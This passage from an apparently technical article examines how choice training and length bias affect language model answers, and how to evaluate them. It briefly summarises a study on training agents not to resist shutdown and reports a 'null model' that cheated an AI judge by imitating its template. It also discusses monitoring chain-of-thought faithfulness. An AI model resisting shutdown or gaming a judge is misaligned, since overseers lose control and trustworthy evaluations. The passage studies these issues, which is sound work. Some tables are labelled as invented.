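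A more targeted approach is to create pairs that separate content from length. Kim, Oh and Lee generate such pairs to train the reward model in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. For the gamble prompt, one pair could contain the explained answer and a padded version with the same content, and another could contain the explained and padded answers at equal length. These pairs are hard to write because cutting a long answer can remove a reason the reader needed.

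Other repairs change the score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes earlier work that gives a reward model separate outputs for length and quality. It also proposes a correction for an already trained reward model that needs only a batch of responses the model has scored. This takes little extra work, but a batch of ordinary chat answers may reveal little about how the reward model treats a one-letter answer.

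*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) allows for a nonlinear length bias. Its method trains a small second model to predict the reward from length, then retrains the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the second model's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The paper reports higher length-controlled win rates and less verbosity with DPO and with best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses. Neither result covers reinforcement learning. Forcing the correlation toward zero may also remove a real relationship between length and usefulness. If explained answers are both longer and more useful than bare letters, a reward model should score them higher, and the developer needs that difference after choice training.

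*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also trains a reward model to rely less on superficial features. Policies trained with this reward model had the highest length-controlled win rate of the methods compared, but another method had a higher raw win rate. Users' preference between the two would depend on whether the extra length was useful to them.

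A reward model can also learn that the right length depends on the request. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues keep the response fixed and compare two versions of the prompt, one of which adds a length requirement. For example, the explained answer to the gamble question has about 30 words, so it suits the original prompt better than a version that demands at least 100 words. For a rejected response, the added requirement is one that the response meets, so it suits the modified prompt better than the original. Because both sides of each comparison contain the same response, length alone cannot decide which is better.

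Cai and colleagues report that their reward model outperformed other debiasing methods, and that the matching version of DPO produced the highest-quality answers in the fewest words. Their approach suits the IFEval problem because it could teach a reward model to score a bare letter highly when the user asked for one. It helps less when the prompt doesn't specify a length, as in the original gamble question. When the prompt does specify one, a model can meet the word count as easily with padding as with an explanation.

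Several variants of DPO divide a response's log-probability by its length to discourage verbosity. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues found in *REFA* that models can then meet the training objective by cutting low-quality responses short instead of learning from their content. A developer who uses such a method to keep choice training from shortening answers could therefore make them shorter.

Removing length bias does not remove a reward model's other biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bias toward paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt. The padded answer to the gamble question is mostly copied words, so a reward model with no length bias could still score it highly.

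### When two length biases cancel

Choice training can shorten responses while a length-biased preference reward lengthens them, and the two effects can cancel out in the average without making any answer better. Suppose half the prompts in a mixed batch are choices, half are general requests, and responses to both average 200 tokens before training. If the choice answers then shrink to 20 tokens and padding lengthens the general answers to 380, the batch average is still 200. Plotting the two kinds of prompt separately would reveal the problem.

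Separate plots don't help when both rewards apply to the same response. In the two-style example, suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to any 200-token response, whatever it contains. The short style earns 0.90 and the long style earns 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. Length no longer affects the total reward, so the mean stays at 110 tokens and the training chart shows no problem. But the reward doesn't favor useful explanation over padding, since both get the same 0.1.

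Developers can check for this before training by having the reward model score the bare, explained and padded answers to a set of choice prompts. The explained answer should score higher than a padded answer of the same length, and the bare letter should score highest when the prompt asks for only a letter. Increasing the reward's weight will reinforce padding if the reward model gets the first comparison wrong, and will teach the language model to ignore requests for short answers if it gets the second wrong.

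## How can an evaluation tell a useful short answer from an empty one?

A test that scores only choices gives the bare letter and the explained answer to the gamble prompt the same score, and a test that scores length would rate the padded answer highest. An evaluation has to check whether the text that training removed contained something the user needed.

### What choice scores miss

Two safety projects from 2026 trained models on choices and reported results that would look the same if the models had stopped explaining themselves. In one, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained models to be neutral about when they get shut down, because an agent with a preference about this might resist shutdown. Their reward, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), encourages a model to vary how long it runs and to do as well as possible in whatever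 time it has chosen.

In a typical prompt, the model can take a coin worth 2, or press a button that delays shutdown and take a coin worth 4. It faces the same prompt 32 times, and attempt i earns

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the model could have collected in the running time it chose, a is the number of earlier attempts with that running time, and k is the number of running times available. With two running times and λ = 0.8, repeating the first choice on the second attempt multiplies the reward by 0.89, while switching multiplies it by 1.12. Apart from this dependence on earlier attempts, DReST is a choice reward.

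The project measures usefulness as the fraction a model collects of the most value available in the chosen running time. A model that takes the best coin on every run therefore scores 1, whether the run is short or long. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.000 on 1,000 test prompts. A later version of the study trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 2,048 prompts, and both scored 1.000 on 500 prompts from new kinds of task. In that later test, the researchers read the probability the model assigned to each option label and generated no text, so a model that had stopped writing full sentences could have scored just as well. The researchers caution that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, but the reason they give is that it ignores how much the model could have collected in a longer run.

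The first version of the study prints eight responses from trained models. Its prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, responses stopped at 50 tokens, and the KL coefficient was zero. All eight responses state the choice and then explain it, though several break off at the limit. This fits the argument that a choice reward puts no steady pressure on text after the answer, but eight examples are very few, and the prompt had asked for the explanation. One explanation wrongly claims that pressing the button brings no immediate advantage, although the button gives access to a coin worth twice as much. That response still counted as fully useful because it took the best coin for a short run.

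The scores reported in the gamble study by Zhang and colleagues also would not reveal shortened answers to open-ended requests. Their benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, limits training prizes to 100 dollars and then measures how often the model picks the cautious option when far more is at stake. At astronomical stakes, DPO reached 52% and activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, reached 39%, both below supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues checked general ability with MMLU-Redux, a revised set of MMLU questions, and found no significant loss. But those questions are multiple-choice too, so a model that answered every request with one letter could pass, though nothing suggests that these models did so.

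Changing the format of a task can expose habits that the original format hides. Dhoot and colleagues rewrote the gamble test in five ways, for example by placing the decision inside a larger piece of work or by removing the list of options and asking the model to divide a budget freely. Without the list, models trained on the original format often answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. Two Qwen models trained this way chose the right action in 46% to 57% of the altered tasks, while versions that had instead learned a written description of a cautious character reached 90% and 95%. On two Gemma models, however, the format-trained versions did as well as the character-trained ones or better. One character-trained Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every gamble near the point of indifference. Dhoot and colleagues still scored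 actions in these tests, and they measured general ability with MMLU-Redux and GPQA, which are both multiple-choice.

### Length-controlled win rates

Chat benchmarks compare whole answers. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 requests, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the tested model's answer being better. Because the judge favours longer answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the win rate for length.

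They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first term is the difference in quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the regression's weight on length. The tanh function levels off, so further length matters little once one answer is much longer than the other. The last term accounts for some requests being harder than others. To get the controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds into a probability for each request, and average the probabilities.

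If the quality term is 0.2, the length term is −0.6 and the last term is zero, the log-odds are −0.4 and the raw win rate is 40%. Removing the length term raises the log-odds to 0.2 and gives a controlled win rate of 55%, so the answers lose to the baseline only when the length term is included.

The correction works well for its original purpose. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between the benchmark and Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The controlled rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), it ranged from 23% to 29% as the length requested from one model varied.

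Controlling for length can be misleading in choice training, because the model may lose content by shortening its responses. If the −0.6 arises because the model dropped its reasons, users have lost useful content, and the length-controlled figure of 55% doesn't reflect that loss. The regression uses only lengths and verdicts, so it gives 55% whether the judge marks responses down for being short or for missing content.

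Correcting for length is probably most misleading when the collapse is partial. Suppose a model answers half of all requests in full, at the baseline's length, and wins 50% of those comparisons. It answers the other half with a few words and wins 5%. Its raw win rate is 27.5%, but a simple version of the regression would attribute the whole difference to length and report a controlled rate of 50%, as if no answers had collapsed. Dubois and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ, which is now part of the method, lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The same manipulation added 40.8 points to the win rate under a cruder correction,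 which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers.

A complete collapse can also make the length correction unreliable. If the baseline's answers average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the model always writes one token, Δ/s is about −3 and tanh(Δ/s) stays close to −1 on almost every request. The regression then has no long answers from which to estimate the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, that its estimates can be poor without them, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. It suggests prompting the model for longer or shorter answers when either kind is missing.

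A developer should therefore report the raw and length-controlled rates together. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does this for methods that limit length in open-ended reinforcement learning. It keeps the answers and verdicts fixed, changes only how the benchmark combines them, and repeats the comparison with a second judge. On hard prompts, its method scored 17.3 after length control, while training on quality alone scored 16.6 and produced much longer answers. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the shorter answers did about as well as the longer ones but were not clearly better.

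Even a high score on both measures doesn't guarantee that an answer has any content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that returned the same text for every AlpacaEval request. The text imitated the judge's template, so the judge failed to identify which answers it was comparing. The null model won 76.9% of comparisons by the raw measure and 86.5% by the controlled one. Zheng and colleagues attributed the gap to the text's short length, which means the correction raised the score of an output with no content.

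This is a deliberate attack on the judge, and choice training doesn't reward a model for discovering it. Simpler replies that were the same for every prompt, such as "Pick me!", scored below 1%. A preference reward from an AI judge would create some incentive to find such weaknesses, but a person reading a few dozen answers would notice this one immediately.

### How biased are the judges?

How much a win rate needs correcting for length depends on the judge, because recent judges differ in how they treat padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of themselves. Three of the five judge models favoured the padded text, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter text at −0.12. When the short answer was instead a cut-off version of a complete one, all the judges preferred the complete version 88%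 to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude could therefore tell filler from missing content, which is the distinction that matters after choice training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found similar differences among reward models on school mathematics.

Another audit, *Reliability without Validity* (2026), found almost no verbosity bias. It measured 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, and none had a bias above 0.011. It used only one set of judge instructions and one way of comparing lengths, and it warns against assuming that the bias has gone from other tasks. Length can also affect a judge's accuracy without biasing it toward longer or shorter answers. On three of the six datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four strong judges became less accurate as outputs grew longer, but on one dataset some judges did better with longer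 outputs.

Judges prefer longer answers partly because those answers contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) asked models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and win rates rose with the amount of information. But the more informative answer can be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges of answers about images and found that this was true of 32% of the pairs in one benchmark. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on that benchmark, but their accuracy fell to slightly above guessing when the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%.

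Human raters can also mistake length for quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs deliberately made to differ in quality, and the better output was almost always longer. In one set of comparisons, raters preferred the better output 70.3% of the time. After a model rewrote the outputs so that the better one was shorter, this fell to 43.7%. The average of the two is 57.0%, so about 13 of the original 20 points above chance went with length and 7 remained. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove a 13-point bias, because the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis and the rewriting may have damaged some of the shorter ones. Human ratings alone therefore can't show whether a shortened answer has lost anything.

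A developer can at least measure a particular judge's length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines this as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better, minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. A judge that is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 60% on the second has a bias of 30 points. For choice training, the second kind should include the hardest case, a bare correct answer against a long and persuasive wrong one. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) builds such pairs by pairing a single line that gives the correct final answer with a strong model's incorrect reasoning.

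### Measuring content directly

A more direct approach is to list what each request needs and check whether the answer supplies it. For the gamble prompt, the list might have four items.

| Item | Bare letter | Explained answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks Draw A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives A's chance of paying out | No | Yes | No |
| Mentions that B is worth more on average | No | Yes | No |
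| Gives B's chance of paying nothing | No | Yes | No |
| Items met | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Words | 1 | About 30 | About 200 |

The padded answer scores no higher than the bare letter, despite being about 200 times as long. If the prompt ends with "Reply with only the letter", the list changes to two items: picking A and adding nothing else. The bare letter then meets both, while the explained answer meets only the first.

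For factual requests, the items on the list are facts, and the score is the share of them that the answer includes. For tasks, the items are steps or parts. Even short instructions for changing a tyre need to include loosening the nuts before raising the car. Developers should write the lists before training, working from the request and without looking at the reference model's answers. A list drawn from those answers would reward the reference model's habits, including its padding. An AI grader can then check one item at a time, which is probably less open to length bias than asking it which of two answers is better. A person should still check a sample of the grades.

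A checklist should be paired with a measure of padding, because an answer can meet every item and still be full of needless text. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of needless length and describes one such measure, ConCISE, which produces compressed versions of an answer and uses a judge to check that they keep the meaning. An answer that can shrink by 80% without losing anything was mostly padding, whereas the explained answer to the gamble prompt could hardly shrink at all. Dividing the number of items met by length would be a worse measure, because a single letter that meets one item would score higher than any explanation.

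The strictest test is whether a reader can use the answer. Suppose readers see the gamble prompt, but half of them learn that they should care about the average payout. For them, draw B is now the right choice. An answer that mentions B's higher average lets them correct the choice, while the bare letter A may mislead them. In an invented result, 60% of these readers choose B with no answer to read, 45% after the bare letter and 90% after the explained answer. The test needs the group with no answer because any answer would look useful if readers could have chosen correctly on their own. Tests with readers are slow and expensive, so developers may want to save them for the kinds of request where checklists and win rates disagree.

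### Asking for detail

The simplest way to test whether a model can still supply the content missing from its short answers is to request a full explanation after each one and score that explanation with the same checklist. If the score matches the reference model's after the same request, training has changed the model's default but left the ability in place. If the score stays low, the model may have lost the knowledge, the habit of writing at length, or the ability to follow the request. InstructBLIP's reply of "yes" to a user who wanted a detailed explanation would fail this test.

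The score should depend on content, because a model asked for more detail can respond with padding. In the AlpacaEval experiments, asking Alpaca-7B, a weak early chat model, for as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate only from 2.6% to 2.9%, because longer answers could not make up for the model's limited knowledge.

It helps to test the request both in the original prompt and as a follow-up. In the original prompt, it can change the choice because the model may reason before it answers, whereas a follow-up can only produce a justification for a choice already made. A fluent justification doesn't prove that the model chose for that reason. Short answers by default can still cause harm even if the model passes this test, because many users won't ask twice, and a user who doesn't know that an important warning is missing has no reason to.

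The detailed answers have a second use. They provide the long responses that the AlpacaEval regression lacks when a model has collapsed completely.

### When the reasoning gets shorter

A shortened chain of thought needs its own evaluation because most users read only the answer, while developers may monitor the reasoning for mistakes or bad intentions. The reasoning is useful to developers if it is faithful, meaning it states what actually led to the answer.

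Two researchers studied this in a short project in early 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics, using a variant of GRPO with a length penalty on correct responses:

R = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 or 0, σ is the logistic function, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than the average correct response to the same prompt. At α = 0.4, a correct response of average length scores 0.80. A correct response one standard deviation shorter scores 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer scores 0.71.

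The faithfulness test used 5,000 MMLU questions, each asked with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. When the hint made a model switch its answer, an AI judge checked whether the reasoning used the hint to justify the choice. The share of faithful cases rose with the strength of the penalty, and roughly in line with how much training had shortened the models' reasoning on a separate mathematics test.

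Earlier work had reported that length penalties reduce faithfulness, but it measured faithfulness by searching the reasoning for words such as "professor". Under that method, a model that mentions the professor, resolves to think independently and then picks the professor's option counts as faithful. The two researchers reproduced most of the earlier numbers with the keyword method and found the opposite trend with their own. They also checked whether faithfulness rose because the trained model was writing more short responses, which had always been more faithful. That shift left about 59% of the increase unexplained for the most heavily penalised model.

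The result shows that models can be more honest about a hint when their reasoning is shorter, but this can't hold at every length, because an empty chain of thought can't mention a hint. The shortest reasoning in the project was still about 15% of its original length. The models were small, and the penalty shortened their reasoning gradually while accuracy held up. A choice reward could remove the reasoning more abruptly.

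In the same project, training also changed how a model approached a task by default. Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. Before training, it went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of the failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it returned to its original strategy. Each percentage comes from 100 attempts, and the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is suggestive rather than certain.

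In a coding task, the model had to move one method out of a class and return the complete code. The most heavily penalised model often made this change and then stopped, leaving out later methods that needed no editing. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully. The model could still do the task, but a user who pasted its incomplete answer into a project would have lost working code. A judge that read the chain of thought could not detect the omission.

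The project had a judge compare the final answers that models trained with and without the penalty gave to 100 ordinary chat requests from real users. The judge found similar rates of confusion, invented facts, and answers with too much or too little information. A model can evidently reason much less on mathematics without its chat answers becoming noticeably worse, at least in a test of this size.

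### A protocol with four training arms

To find out what choice training does to answers, and whether the remedies work, a developer can compare four versions of one model:

- The reference arm is the model before choice training.
- The choice-only arm trains on the choice reward alone.
- The anchored arm adds a KL penalty, measured on general prompts as well as choice prompts.
- The mixed arm adds a preference reward on general prompts.

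The three trained arms should use the same choice prompts, the same number of updates on them and the same loss function, preferably one with a constant divisor. Each arm needs several random seeds. The general prompts used for the anchor or the preference reward must not appear in the evaluation. An anchor can preserve length just by slowing learning, so the fairest comparison is between checkpoints with equal accuracy on the choice task.

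The evaluation prompts should call for answers of different lengths. If they all called for long answers, a model that always wrote at length would look ideal.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | The gamble prompt, ending "Reply with only the letter" | One letter |
| Choice with no stated length | The original gamble prompt | The choice and the reason for it |
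| Choice with reasons requested | The gamble prompt, ending "Explain your decision" | The choice, the reason and what speaks for the other draw |
| Short fact | "What is the capital of Peru?" | A word or a sentence |
| Explanation | "How does compound interest work?" | A definition, a worked example and the effect of time |
| Procedure | "How do I change a tyre?" | Every necessary step, in order |
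| Finished text | "Write a letter disputing a bank fee" | A complete letter, ready to send |

For each kind of prompt, the developer records the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately, the checklist score before and after a request for detail, and the raw and controlled win rates. If the share of passed checklists falls from 80% to 70%, the drop is about 3.3 standard errors with 400 prompts of one kind, so a real loss of that size should be detectable, but ten prompts of each kind would be too few.

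An invented set of results for the explanation prompts shows how the measures work together.

| Arm | Right choices | Answer length in tokens | Checklist score | Checklist score after asking for detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 200 | 80% | 85% |
| Choice only | 90% | 60 | 45% | 84% |
| Anchored | 90% | 170 | 78% | 85% |
| Mixed | 90% | 270 | 80% | 85% |

Choice training shortened the model's explanations and removed almost half their content, but the model can still supply that content when asked. The anchored arm became slightly more concise with almost no loss of content. The mixed arm kept its content but used 35% more text than the reference to convey it, which suggests padding. A developer who looked only at length would have ranked the mixed arm first.

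Real results will be less tidy, and the same fall in length can call for different responses depending on the other measures.

| Result, compared with the reference | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers, same checklist score | The model has cut padding | Confirm with a small test on readers |
| Shorter answers, lower score, full recovery on request | The default has changed | Add an anchor or a preference reward on general prompts |
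| Shorter answers, lower score, little recovery on request | The model has lost an ability or no longer follows the request | Return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain on full example answers |
| Longer answers, same checklist score | The model is padding | Test the reward model on padded and unpadded pairs |
| Lower raw win rate, same controlled rate | The judge dislikes short text, or content has gone | Decide by the checklist score |
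| Letter-only prompts get explanations | The preference reward is overriding instructions | Add letter-only prompts to the preference training |
| Same answers, much shorter reasoning | The model reasons more briefly, or has stopped reasoning | Test harder problems and faithfulness to hints |
| Similar averages, large differences between kinds of prompt | Gains on some requests hide losses on others | Report each kind separately |
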